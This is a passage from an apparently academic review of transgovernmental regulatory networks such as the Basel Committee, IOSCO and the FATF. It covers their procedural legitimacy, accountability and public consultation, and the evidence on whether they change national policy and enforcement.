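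Some international bodies already used or required procedural safeguards. The Financial Action Task Force let a country comment before blacklisting it. The World Trade Organization's appeal body faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal chance to be heard. Sports authorities had to give an athlete written reasons for a doping penalty. People affected by a World Bank project could complain to an Inspection Panel that the Bank had broken its own policies, although the panel could only report and recommend, not stop the project.

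All these decisions single out a particular country, athlete or project, whereas regulatory networks mostly write general standards. Kingsbury and colleagues admit that the new duties were much weaker for such standards. Few bodies gave outsiders a right to take part in rulemaking, and most had no practice of giving reasons for their rules. The extent of any right of review was unresolved. This is a serious gap, because a blacklisted country knows it has something to complain about, but a small firm that pays slightly more for a loan is unlikely to trace the cost to a committee in Basel.

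The duties also lack a firm legal basis. Treaties that set administrative procedures usually bind states, not networks, so a network that opens its proceedings to outsiders generally does so voluntarily and could close them again. National law can fill part of the gap because officials must still follow it when they work abroad. Some American regulators, for instance, invite public comment before they negotiate an international standard. But if every member had to follow a different national procedure, members might struggle to agree on anything.

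### The Basel II consultations

Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, present the Basel Committee as a working example, despite its reputation as a closed club. The committee had negotiated the 1988 accord in private and announced it only when it was finished, but when it replaced the accord, it published drafts and invited comments from anyone.

| Date | What the committee published | Comments received |
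|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | An outline of the new approach | More than 200 |
| January 2001 | A full proposal of 541 pages, with supporting papers | 259 |
| 2003 | A third version | 187 |
| Later in 2003 | A narrower proposal on credit losses | 52 |

The committee posted comments on its website and gave reasons for its revisions. It ran four studies of how the rules would affect banks' capital, using data from more than 350 banks in over 40 countries. It also set up a liaison group with supervisors from non-member countries, who played a key role in adding a simpler version of the rules as an option.

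The drafts changed a good deal. The committee lowered the capital charge for loans to small businesses, dropped a proposed minimum charge for operational risk (the risk of losses from such things as fraud or computer failure), and revised the role of credit ratings. Barr and Miller say it is difficult to know whether the comments or the regulators' own discussions produced these changes, and think that both probably contributed. For example, European banks had complained about the small-business charge in their comments, but the German chancellor had also objected to it, and the committee would have heard that objection without a website for comments.

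The evidence from the United States is more convincing. In 2003 American banking agencies asked the public how they should apply the new accord and what positions they should take in the remaining negotiations. They received 125 comments, more than 25 of them from community organisations, whereas only one community group had written to Basel about the 2001 draft. Most of the groups that wrote to the American agencies were worried about how the rules would treat investments in lenders that serve poor neighbourhoods. They could see how the proposal might affect their funding, and they knew where to send their comments. The drafts from Basel helped them by showing what the regulators were negotiating before it was final.

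The American agencies also disagreed in public. The Federal Reserve largely supported the new accord, while the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, attacked its complexity. The agency that insures deposits warned that the accord would let banks' capital fall well below the levels that American law then required. When the fourth impact study showed a much larger fall in capital than expected, the United States postponed the new rules. The delay shows that regulators in at least one powerful country could still change course after the international agreement, which counts against Zaring's argument that national consultation came too late to matter.

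A small country has less room to do this. Barr and Miller acknowledge that many countries outside the committee had little choice but to adopt the 1988 accord, because banks needed to meet it to do business in the main financial markets and the IMF and the World Bank treated it as a sign of sound policy. A finance ministry in such a country could hold an excellent consultation and still find it too expensive to act on the responses.

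### A standard for bodies that cannot be fully democratic

Global administrative law lists procedures, but it does not settle how many a body needs before people should accept its authority. In *The legitimacy of global governance institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject two simpler tests before proposing their own.

One possible basis for legitimacy is the consent of states. But a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on to an international body, and a weak democracy may join only because staying out would harm it too much. Another is global democracy, in which everyone would have an equal say. That would require a worldwide public used to debating common problems, a free press, and institutions to check abuses of power. No such public exists, and many states are not democratic themselves.

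Their own "Complex Standard" has three parts:

1. Democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to the institution. A few may refuse without making it illegitimate.
2. The institution meets three substantive conditions. It does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights (minimal moral acceptability). No feasible alternative would bring significantly greater benefits (comparative benefit). Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals (institutional integrity).
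3. The institution provides reliable information and justifies its main policies in public, so that outsiders can judge whether it meets these conditions and can challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

These are presumptions rather than strict requirements. People might reasonably accept an institution that failed one of the substantive conditions if it protected basic rights and the alternatives were worse.

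The demand for information matters most because outsiders can seldom tell directly whether an institution is effective or follows its own rules, but they can usually tell whether it is withholding the facts they would need to judge. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to someone buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can fairly assume something is wrong.

On this view, accountability alone is not enough, because an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect. So outsiders must also be able to argue about whom the institution answers to, and they need the skill to use what it publishes. Campaign groups and researchers would check the information and make it usable, and national legislatures would put pressure on the institution. By this standard,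 a network could publish everything and still fall short because no one independent could make sense of it.

The Basel Committee met this standard much better in 2004 than in 1988, but still only in part. It published its drafts and reasons, and no existing treaty organisation could have done its work. But consent was weak among democracies outside the committee, which stood to lose by refusing. Most of the scrutiny came from banks, which had strong reasons to examine the drafts closely but no reason to speak for borrowers or depositors.

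The standard also sets a low moral minimum. A capital rule that made credit more expensive for poor countries and cheaper for rich ones would not violate the human rights that are least disputed. Buchanan and Keohane know of complaints that rich countries take an unfair share of the benefits, but they think there is too little agreement about fairness to build more into the standard, so they leave the question to continuing public debate. This is reasonable if poor countries can take part in that debate, but otherwise it offers them little. The standard has no formula for weighing its conditions against each other, so two people who agree on the facts may still reach different verdicts.

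### How to hold experts to account

Someone still has to judge whether the experts' published reasons are any good. Holst and Molander (2017), in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, treat this as a problem of institutional design. They accept that modern democracies cannot govern well without experts, and reply to four common worries: that nobody can be sure who the experts are, that political decisions involve moral questions on which there are no experts, that experts make mistakes, and that they may serve private interests.

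Holst and Molander take from the philosopher Alvin Goldman four clues that laypeople can use to judge an expert: how well the expert argues against rivals, whether other experts agree, how often the expert has been right before, and whether interests or biases may distort the expert's judgement. None is reliable alone. An expert with no stake in the matter can still be wrong, for example. Agreement is weak evidence if the experts have not examined the matter independently. If ten bank supervisors rely on the same model of losses, their agreement is hardly better evidence than the opinion of one. Laypeople therefore end up trusting a whole community of experts to correct its members, and the practical task is to make that trust reasonable.

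Holst and Molander propose several ways to do so. The most basic is peer criticism, in which experts enforce the norms of honest inquiry on one another. Laws and guidelines can support it by requiring experts to use scientific findings where they exist, to base every conclusion on an explicit written argument, and to publish the background material. Authorities can also penalise sloppy work. Written reasons are useful even if few citizens read them, because a rival expert who did not take part in the discussions can check them for mistakes.

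Peer criticism works badly when all the peers think alike. Holst and Molander recognise that a bias shared by most of a community is especially hard for outsiders to detect. This is a good argument for mixed membership, since a labour economist on a banking committee might notice an error that ten supervisors had missed. It differs from Baker's complaint that finance officials exclude the people their rules affect. But Holst and Molander caution that making expert bodies more inclusive can reduce the quality of their discussion, so designers have to weigh inclusiveness against quality.

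They also think that experts can separate facts from values more often than critics suppose. When regulating a toxic chemical, someone has to decide which harms count, whether it matters who suffers them, and how much environmental damage is tolerable in return for economic gain. After that, measuring the harm is largely a scientific task. A banking committee could work the same way by stating how often it would let a large bank fail and, separately, how much capital would keep failures to that rate. Legislators could then dispute the failure rate without having to master the capital calculation. The separation is never complete, because scientists must also decide how many studies are enough to establish a harm, and that depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. But even a partial separation would reveal much of what Kennedy accuses experts of hiding.

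### Whether ministries and parliaments hold officials to account

Most of these proposals assume that national politicians will act on what they learn. In *An accountability deficit?*, van Osch, de Ruiter and Yesilkagit (2021) examined whether they do by studying Dutch officials in four European networks. They interviewed 26 civil servants, read several hundred documents and spent 11 working days observing meetings. They expected the kind of accountability to depend on what a network does and who runs it. Officials who only swap information could answer to fellow professionals or to their managers, but those who harmonise national rules should answer to politicians or face formal audits, because their decisions change policy at home.

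| Network | Task | Run by | Main form of accountability expected | Found? | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPEL (environmental enforcement) | Sharing information | Members | To fellow professionals | Yes | 11 |
| EReg (vehicle and driver registration) | Sharing information | Secretariat | To managers | Yes | 8 |
| WENRA (nuclear safety) | Harmonising rules | Members | To politicians | No | 4 |
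| EA (accreditation of testing bodies) | Harmonising rules | Secretariat | To auditors, under formal rules | Yes | 3 |

Van Osch and colleagues conclude that the accountability deficit is smaller than many scholars claim, since three of the four networks had the kind of accountability that suited them. That count is generous, because politicians were not the main check in any of the four. One official in the environmental network described telling the ministry what position the Netherlands would take and treating silence as approval. The ministry had seldom objected over the years. Such light oversight does little harm when officials are exchanging information on waste shipments, and it probably did little harm that the directors in the vehicle network were rather passive as well.

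It matters more in nuclear safety, where the network's reference levels lead to changes in national rules. The ministry took no part in that work. An interviewee recalled that in parliamentary debates someone from the nuclear regulator sat beside the minister "telling her what to do". The regulator is an independent agency. Van Osch sees this as a common source of the problem, because a minister can be responsible for a task without running the organisation that performs it. The Netherlands took preliminary steps in 2020 to give politicians limited control.

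The findings for the two harmonising networks rest on only seven interviews, and the researchers could not observe the networks' meetings. All four networks are closely linked to the European Union, and the Netherlands has unusually strong regulators. The study therefore cannot show how often parliaments neglect networks elsewhere.

The United States does somewhat better on paper. Congress requires its regulators to report before they agree to recommendations from groups such as the Basel Committee, and it held hearings before and after Basel II. But Barr and Miller consider hearings a weak form of control. Congress cannot threaten to cut the Federal Reserve's budget, because the Fed funds itself with interest on its securities.

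Freyburg, Krizic and colleagues (2017) make a broader comparison in *Democratic governance and transgovernmental networks*. They scored seven networks in banking, competition and environmental policy on features such as transparency, access for outside groups, accountability and reasoned discussion. The European Banking Authority scored highest. It held open consultations on draft standards and required staff to share information with citizens who asked for it. The Basel Committee was in the middle, while the European Competition Network gave outside groups no right to take part. Networks with more autonomy from their member states tended to have more democratic procedures, which suggests that officials may adopt such procedures partly to make up for weak national control, though seven cases are too few to establish this. The scores also come mainly from written rules and other documents,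 so a consultation can raise a network's score even if nobody reads the replies.

### What the public accepts

Having a right to govern is different from being believed to have one. Researchers can study people's beliefs about a network's legitimacy with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an international body and compare how legitimate each group thinks it is. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers must come from the descriptions or from chance.

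Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg published such an experiment in 2019, conducted in four countries in different parts of the world and covering economic, security and climate organisations. Both an organisation's procedures and its performance affected how legitimate people considered it, which counts against the view that the public cares only about results. But the experiment concerned formal international organisations, and most people have never heard of IOSCO or of a nuclear regulators' network. Survey respondents also react to a description of fair procedures, so they would presumably approve just as much of a consultation that officials ignored if they didn't know it had been ignored.

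### Whether consultation changes decisions

Critics can use Barr and Miller's own figures to dispute their argument. The industry sent most of the comments, since few others would read a 541-page text on bank capital. When the American agencies asked about their detailed guidance on measuring risk, they received only 18 comments, nearly all from very large firms. The committee had opened its process partly because financial institutions pressed it to. Consultation may simply have given the best-organised interest another way to influence the rules, while letting the committee cite hundreds of letters as proof of its openness.

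The timing is just as troubling, because the committee had set the limits of the discussion before the public could comment. The 1999 paper named three approaches that the committee would explore: improving the existing accord, using banks' own measurements of risk, and using models of a bank's whole loan portfolio. A plain gearing ratio was not among them. People could comment on the options that the committee already considered respectable. The large banks' early access, which Lall described, makes this worse, because a later public consultation cannot undo their advantage.

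Defenders can reply that banks would lobby anyway. If the committee stopped asking for comments, the community lenders would lose their chance to object, while the banks would keep calling the supervisors they already knew. Publishing the letters also lets a journalist or legislator compare what the banks wanted with what they got. The American round shows that other groups do comment when they can see what is at stake and an agency they know invites them.

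This is a good reason to keep consultations, but it does not show that they give people an equal say. To do that, a network would have to consult while it was still choosing between approaches, answer the main objections in writing, and probably help poorer groups pay for analysis. Barr and Miller warn that if the requirements become too heavy, regulators may move their real negotiations somewhere more informal, where the public would see less than before.

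To find out whether a procedure changes decisions, researchers would need the network's internal drafts from before the consultation, which would show what its members had already decided. The number of comments or revisions is not enough. Researchers could then look for requests that came only from outsiders. If a community lender asked for a change that no bank or member government supported, and the network made it after having planned otherwise, the consultation very likely caused the change. The small business charge in Basel II fails this test because banks and a chancellor wanted the same thing.

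A comparison within one organisation would also help. According to Kingsbury and colleagues, the OECD introduced notice and comment in some areas but not in others. Researchers could compare how much drafts changed in each, and in whose favour, though they would have to account for the OECD probably having introduced the procedure in the areas where it already faced the most criticism. If drafts changed no more with consultation than without it, or changed only where a powerful member had objected, the procedure would have had little effect except on the network's reputation.

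## Do networks change what governments do?

Slaughter expects regulators who meet regularly to learn from one another and improve their countries' rules. Verdier expects a network to achieve little unless its members gain from cooperating anyway or its strongest members insist. Researchers can test these predictions by looking at what governments did after their officials joined a network.

A government might ban insider trading, or trading shares on information the public does not have. Its regulator might then prosecute offenders, and company directors might stop trading on what they know. A network can bring about the ban without getting the regulator to enforce it.

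Countries in a network may end up with the same rule for several reasons. Their officials may learn from colleagues that it works, or lenders and powerful governments may penalize countries that refuse it. The countries that joined might also have adopted the rule anyway, in which case the network changed nothing.

### Countries that might have changed anyway

Bach and Newman (2010), in *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence*, collected data on insider-trading rules in 116 countries between 1977 and 2006. Countries whose regulators cooperated more closely with colleagues abroad had more similar rules, and powerful regulators inside the networks influenced which rules spread. These findings may partly support both Slaughter's view and Verdier's.

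Its main weakness is that countries choose whether to cooperate. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries are eager to attract foreign investors. Each eager country has an 80% chance of banning insider trading and each of the others has a 20% chance, whether or not it belongs to a network. If eager countries also join networks more often, members will be more likely than non-members to ban insider trading, even though membership has no effect.

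| | Members | Members with a ban | Non-members | Non-members with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager for investors | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Not eager | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

In this example, members are more than twice as likely as non-members to have a ban, even though the network has no effect. Statisticians call this problem selection. A researcher who compared eager members with eager non-members would find that 80% of each group had a ban, so membership made no difference. But she would first have to work out which countries were eager, and nobody publishes a measure of that.

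Policy changes that appear to come from transgovernmental networks may have other causes. Bach and Newman (2014), in *Domestic drivers of transgovernmental regulatory cooperation*, examined why jurisdictions join these networks and stressed domestic political conditions. *The international and domestic determinants of insider trading laws* explains the spread of these laws without giving networks the main role. In this account, governments compete for investment by protecting shareholders, and their electoral laws affect how far they go.

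Maggetti and Gilardi (2011), in *The policy-making structure of European regulatory networks*, partly avoided the problem by studying countries that all belonged to one network, the Committee of European Securities Regulators. For 29 national regulators between 2001 and 2010, they counted the years each pair had spent together on the network's board and in its working groups. Regulators with many such ties had a central position. They then compared how far central and less central regulators had adopted a voluntary 2003 standard on checking companies' financial reports. Adopting the standard meant making it compulsory at home.

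Central regulators had adopted more of it by 2006, but most of the others caught up by 2010. On a scale from 0 (nothing adopted) to 1 (everything adopted), Maggetti and Gilardi's estimates imply the following:

rise between 2006 and 2010 = 0.70 − 0.65 × score in 2006

A country that scored 0.2 in 2006 would rise by 0.57, to 0.77, while one that scored 0.8 would rise by only 0.18, to 0.98. The gap between them would shrink from 0.60 to 0.21. Some of this catching up is arithmetic, since a country near the top of the scale has little room to rise. Still, most of Europe had made a voluntary standard compulsory within seven years. Maggetti and Gilardi looked at three of the committee's standards and a set of guidelines, and found that only Austria and Iceland had adopted none of the standards.

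Countries with central positions in the network may have adopted the standard early because they had more at stake. Among newer members of the European Union, those with larger financial industries tended to be more central. Maggetti and Gilardi think better information is the more likely reason, because a central position affected how quickly a country adopted the standard more than how much of it the country eventually adopted.

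They also chose a favourable case, so they treat the result as an upper limit for European networks. The committee had unusually strong powers and a formal structure, and its members adopted this standard more consistently than its others. The scores come from the committee's own review panel and cover rules, not how well anyone supervised company accounts. *The Politics of Network Governance in Europe*, a similar study of energy regulators, calls the evidence on what networks do to policy "still quite limited".

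### An agreement that changed enforcement

IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, provides better evidence of a change in practice. If a director of a foreign company cheats American investors, the bank records and witnesses are usually abroad, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no power to demand them. After the September 2001 attacks, when governments wanted to cut off money for terrorism, IOSCO drew up a memorandum under which regulators promise to obtain such evidence for one another. Like other such memoranda, it is not binding, but IOSCO checks each applicant's laws before letting it join, and members cannot refuse a request because of bank secrecy or because the conduct is legal in their own country.

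Silvers (2021), in *Outsourcing and third-party relationships*, a letter to the Financial Stability Board, drew on two of his studies of the memorandum's effects. The main one, *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators* (2020), covers 1,652 foreign companies listed in the United States between 1995 and 2010, with one observation per company per year, or 14,592 in total. He compared how often the SEC took action against a company before and after its home regulator applied to join.

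The SEC acted in 0.63% of company-years before the home regulator's application and in 1.92% after it, about three times as often. Part of that increase was unrelated to the memorandum, because the SEC was pursuing more foreign companies in general, with 2 actions in 1995 and 24 in 2005. Silvers therefore also compared companies within the same year and allowed for lasting differences between their home countries. The odds of an SEC action were still about 2.2 times as high after the home regulator applied. Because these actions are rare, the probability was also roughly 2.2 times as high.

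Selection is less of a worry here than with the insider-trading laws. The push for the memorandum came from heads of government worried about terrorism, not from companies or investors. A country's joining date depended largely on how long it took to change its secrecy laws and how busy the officials checking its application were. Silvers also replaced the joining dates with false ones as a test, and the results fit the true dates best. Early and late joiners showed similar increases.

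The timing was still not random, partly because regulators faced pressure to sign. In 2005 IOSCO gave its members five years to sign or risk losing their votes, and the International Monetary Fund considered membership when it judged a country's financial health. Applicants often had to pass new laws, so nobody can separate the effect of the memorandum from that of the laws. Silvers reasonably replies that the memorandum prompted the laws, but then the evidence supports the whole package of promise, entry check and new law, not the promise alone.

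The enforcement results also concern only the SEC, the most powerful securities regulator in the world, and Verdier could say that a network was bound to work for a member that powerful. But regulators made 4,803 requests under the memorandum in 2017, and fewer than 600 came from the SEC.

The evidence is less clear on whether a network does better than separate deals between pairs of regulators. In *The Effects of Cross-Border Cooperation on Enforcement and Earnings Attributes*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Silvers (2018) reported no discernible change in enforcement from two-country arrangements. The results he published in 2020 are more mixed. A country's first arrangement with the SEC made no clear difference, but the odds of an SEC action were about three times as high where there was a second one. That estimate doesn't account for lasting differences between countries, and few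 countries signed new arrangements in the years studied, so it is weak evidence either way.

Companies and investors seem to have responded as well. Chang and He (2025), in *Regulatory Cooperation, Enforcement, and Accounting Restatements of US-Listed Foreign Firms*, report that foreign companies became less likely to misstate their accounts after their home countries joined. In his second study, Silvers compared investment between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017. Once both countries in a pair had joined, investors in one held about 11% more shares in the other than he would otherwise have expected. He admits he cannot rule out other causes, although any other cause would have had to affect the same pairs of countries at around the time both had joined.

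These findings count against the view that soft law cannot change much. They fit Verdier's prediction that regulators will cooperate to catch fraud, since most of them want to catch it. They fit less well with his doubts about offshore centres and other countries with strict secrecy laws, many of which had to change those laws to join. IOSCO's threat to take away votes probably helped. Silvers warns in his letter that the last holdouts may be the hardest to win over, because as more countries cooperate, those that refuse can attract more business from firms that want to avoid oversight.

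### Blacklists and laws on paper

The Financial Action Task Force applies pressure more openly. Peers review each country's rules against money laundering roughly every ten years, and the task force can then put the country on a public list. The "blacklist" is for the worst cases, and the "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix their faults. Since 2010, the task force has used its harshest measure, a call for other countries to restrict financial dealings, against Iran and North Korea.

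The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks enforce the rules against terrorist financing. She says that blacklisting leads banks to see a country as risky and move money elsewhere, and that the government then changes its laws to get the money back. She found that international banks did move resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse later developed the argument into a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

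The second step, in which banks move their money, now looks doubtful. Morse estimated that a listing reduced a country's cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of its banks' dealings with foreigners, by about 14%, but missing economic data limited that estimate to 10 of the 47 listed countries. When researchers later included all 47 and 88 countries that had never been listed, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found no clear fall in foreign portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. These averages could hide real harm to a few countries, but they do not suggest that banks routinely punish listed ones. Banks already use many conflicting lists and can buy detailed reports on individual customers.

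Even if the later researchers are right, the list may still have caused the laws, because a government that expects banks to move money out will act whether or not they would have done so. In the Philippines and Thailand, industry groups and officials pushed for reform because they feared a listing. Selection is also a problem, because the task force lists countries for their weak controls, which might deter investors even without a list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* therefore examines whether the formal listing itself disrupts the flow of money.

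Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states fully or largely comply with the task force's instruction to make money laundering a crime. Countries also require banks to check whether new customers are likely to launder money, but many banks do this badly. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. The Panama Papers revealed banks and law firms around the world doing business with corrupt officials and organised criminals. Nershi also reports that when researchers tested banks directly, wealthy countries were among the worst performers. Banks in the states that wrote the standard therefore did not necessarily apply it.

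There is some evidence of real change. Researchers studied eight countries in Africa and the Middle East that agreed to follow the task force's recommendations between 2012 and 2020. After the countries agreed, mismatches in their trade records shrank. Such mismatches can arise when traders misstate prices to move money secretly, but honest errors can cause them too. These governments also volunteered, and may have been tightening customs controls for their own reasons. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the many countries that signed up under threat.

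### Bank rules that fit badly

Poorer countries outside the Basel Committee face subtler pressure to adopt its rules. Basel II and Basel III suit large international banks best. Complicated ways of measuring risk are of little use in a country where few borrowers have credit ratings and the supervisor employs a handful of specialists. Many such countries adopted parts of the rules anyway.

*The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Emily Jones and co-authors, 2020) compares eleven countries and regions in Africa, Asia and Latin America to explain why some adopted the Basel banking rules. It found that politicians often wanted to impress foreign investors, and that local banks planning to expand abroad wanted a recognised mark of soundness. Supervisors met foreign colleagues who treated the rules as the professional norm, and the International Monetary Fund and the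 World Bank gave advice that also favoured adopting them. Rwanda, which hoped to become a financial centre, adopted the rules ambitiously although its banking system was small and simple. Ethiopia's government wanted to continue directing credit itself, had no foreign banks to satisfy, and mostly kept its own rules.

Elsewhere the pressures conflicted, for example when a government wanted to look modern to investors but local banks were too weak to meet the new rules. Jones and her co-authors found that some countries in this position adopted the rules but did not enforce them, which they call mock compliance. The title of their chapter on Angola quotes "for the English to see", a Portuguese expression for things done only for show.

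Eleven cases are too few to show how common mock compliance is. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, and officials may prefer to say that they were persuaded rather than pressured. But the comparison includes Ethiopia, which refused to adopt the Basel rules, so it helps identify what was missing there. Ethiopia's supervisors knew the rules as well as anyone, but neither its government nor its banking industry needed foreign approval.

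### Experts who won and experts who lost

Haas provides the best-known evidence that experts can change a government's position. In the 1970s, Mediterranean countries agreed to work together against pollution, although some saw pollution control as a luxury for the rich. Algeria's leaders at first thought it would hold back their industry. Haas traced how ecologists and marine scientists, supported by the United Nations Environment Programme, advised governments and took up posts in them. He then compared countries and found that governments came to support the clean-up more strongly and adopted stricter controls where these experts had gained a firm place in the administration, as in Algeria and Egypt.

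The comparison is useful because the same treaty applied to countries with strong and weak expert groups. But governments appoint their own officials, and a government that hires ecologists may already have decided to take pollution more seriously. If so, the ecologists' appointment was partly a result of the change that Haas thinks they caused.

Haas made a similar case for the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their views worked in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the United Nations Environment Programme, and pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main gases before the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out. Production fell steeply, so the agreement was not adopted only on paper. Here too, learning is hard to separate from interest. The largest producer,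 DuPont, had reason to expect a market for substitutes, and American companies that already faced limits at home wanted foreign rivals to face them too. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which put pressure on governments that the scientists had not convinced.

Both cases are successes, and studying only successes can easily mislead a researcher. Suppose experts were united in nine of ten cases in which they got their way. A researcher who looked only at those cases might conclude that unity brings influence. But if experts were also united in nine of ten cases in which they failed, the comparison would suggest that unity makes no difference. Failures are harder to find because a government that ignores its experts seldom creates a treaty or a new agency that would attract attention.

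In *When Epistemic Communities Fail* (2018), Olga Löblová compared specialists in health technology assessment in Poland and the Czech Republic. These specialists weigh what a medicine or device achieves against what it costs, so that public insurers can decide whether to pay for it. In both countries they formed a community with shared beliefs and wanted a national assessment agency, but only Poland set one up. Löblová concluded that experts need decision makers who want their advice, and that the Czech experts lacked them. Two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the timing of elections, but it does show that a community can meet Haas's definition and still fail to achieve its aim.

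Her finding also refines Haas's theory that uncertainty leads ministers to turn to experts. A minister who is unsure which medicines are worth their price can still prefer to decide case by case, particularly if a published assessment would make it awkward to please a hospital or a drug company.

### Telling the explanations apart

Learning, pressure and selection should produce different patterns of policy change. Officials who have learned something will probably adapt a rule to their own country and keep it even when nobody monitors them. Under pressure, a government is more likely to copy the text closely, pass it just before a deadline and neglect enforcement. If selection explains the change, countries should begin to change before they join the network, and similar countries outside it should change too.

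By these signs, pressure explains much of the spread of money-laundering laws, and of Basel rules in countries that do not enforce them. Learning is a more plausible explanation in the Mediterranean, where Algeria came to want something it had opposed. Countries seem to have needed pressure to join the IOSCO memorandum, but once they had joined, regulators used it thousands of times a year, which few would do just for show. Selection remains a serious rival explanation for the insider-trading laws and for the early adopters in Europe.

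The explanations can also combine. A supervisor may learn from colleagues that a rule is sound and then cite the threat of a blacklist to persuade a reluctant minister to accept it. Researchers who recorded only the law and its date would attribute the law to the threat, while researchers who interviewed the supervisor would probably attribute it to learning.

Networks matter most when they give officials something useful that they cannot get alone, such as evidence held abroad, and when someone checks that a new member can deliver it. Threats can produce laws quickly in countries that depend on foreign money or approval, but a law passed to satisfy reviewers may change little. Experts who cannot make such threats need someone in government who wants to hear from them. The share of all adoption that is only on paper is unknown, because most researchers count rules and few observe enforcement.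 Those who have observed enforcement found sharp differences between fields. The gap between law and practice in money laundering is wide even in rich countries, while practice did change in securities enforcement.

In *What Makes Networks Effective*, Zaring (2009) compared several networks that the SEC had belonged to, so differences between national agencies could not explain why some succeeded and others failed. He notes that scholars do not agree on what counts as success. His method helps to compare networks, but it cannot show what the SEC would have done without them.

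The Financial Action Task Force could provide better evidence with little extra effort. It cannot review every country at once, so some must wait for years. If it chose the order by lot, the countries reviewed early would be similar on average to those still waiting, so the way countries were selected could not explain a difference between them. The task force could also draw lots to decide which countries got training from foreign colleagues well before their review and which got only the usual warning that the results would be public. Researchers would record each country's laws and send test customers with suspicious backgrounds to its banks before and after the review.

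Suppose banks turned away 40% of the test customers in countries still waiting, 42% in countries that had received only the warning and the review, and 60% in countries that had also received the training. The review would have had little effect on how banks behaved, and the training would have had a large one. If the figure was close to 40% in all three groups but the reviewed countries had passed more laws, the task force would have changed laws without changing how banks behaved.

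## Does evidence or membership set the limits of policy?

Haas and Slaughter expect officials to accept a policy once they learn that it works. Baker and Tsingou think acceptance depends more on who takes part in the discussion. It is hard to tell who is right, because the prevailing opinion in an organisation can shift either when its staff change their minds or when people with other views replace them.

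Suppose 20 of an organisation's 100 economists accept limits on foreign capital, and ten years later 60 of its 100 economists do. In the meantime, 30 economists have left and 30 have joined.

| | Economists | Accepted limits at the start | Accepted limits ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed throughout | 70 | 14 | 35 |
| Left | 30 | 6 | |
| Joined | 30 | | 25 |
| In post at the time | 100 | 20 | 60 |

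Of the 40 extra supporters, 21 come from changes of mind and 19 from turnover. Even this count could mislead, because an economist who stayed may have changed only what she says to match her new boss's view, and a newcomer may think differently because the evidence has changed what universities teach. Researchers seldom have such a count, so they rely on timing, documents and participants' memories. They also have to allow for outside events, since a financial crisis can both supply evidence and discredit the people in charge.

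### Capital controls

When governments founded the IMF in 1944, officials widely accepted capital controls, such as taxes on foreign purchases of bonds. Breen writes in *The IMF, Financial Regulation, and Capital Controls* that the Fund's main designers, John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, both wanted it to be able to curb destabilising capital flows. The Fund's founding treaty lets members use whatever controls they need to regulate capital movements.

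In the mid-1980s IMF staff began encouraging countries to drop capital controls. In *Normative change from within*, Chwieroth (2008) attributes this shift to recruitment, adaptation and learning among the staff. He found that neither member states nor the Fund's managers were actively encouraging the staff at the time, although critics often blame Wall Street and the US Treasury. Turnover therefore explains part of the shift, but the new recruits came from a profession whose own views had changed.

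Chwieroth had made a related argument about national governments in 2007. He argued that emerging economies open up to foreign capital when a coherent team of neoliberal economists takes charge of policy, and he tested this by coding the professional training of more than 1,500 policymakers. Selection is a problem here too, because a president who has already decided to let foreign money in will probably appoint economists who agree.

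By 1997 the International Monetary Fund was pressing countries hard to remove restrictions on the movement of capital. It made Russia do so in return for financial support, over the objections of the Russian central bank, and Russia's markets crashed the next year. Michel Camdessus, the Fund's managing director, wanted to amend its founding treaty to make free movement of capital a goal for every member. Then foreign money fled several Asian economies, and countries with capital controls generally came through the crisis better. The United States withdrew its support for the amendment, and the Fund dropped it.

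The Asian crisis was strong evidence against rapid liberalisation, and it ended the campaign for the amendment. But it did not make capital controls respectable inside the Fund. Olivier Blanchard, who became chief economist in 2008, recalled that they "were taboo" when he arrived. If evidence alone set the limits of policy, the staff would have reopened the question ten years earlier.

The debate over capital controls reopened after the 2008 crisis, when investors moved large sums out of rich countries and into emerging economies. Blanchard described a gradual change in which controls went from taboo to a last resort, and then to one tool among several. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, which had gained economic weight since the 1990s, wanted to keep their freedom to regulate capital flows. High-income countries resisted until it was clear that a new framework would not change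 the treaty or create strict legal obligations.

The Fund's staff were also divided. Its Research Department wanted a new role for controls, while the Monetary and Capital Markets Department was the most committed to liberalisation. Kevin Gallagher, a political economist whose account Breen follows, credits a few officials who showed that some controls were consistent with conventional economics. Investors who bring in short-term money ignore the harm to others if they all leave at once, much as a factory owner may ignore the harm from smoke. A tax on inflows can correct for this, and economists who favour free markets already accept taxes on harms of this kind. Seabrooke, in *The politics of world polity*, describes such decisions as the outcome of struggles among the staff, within the board and between the two.

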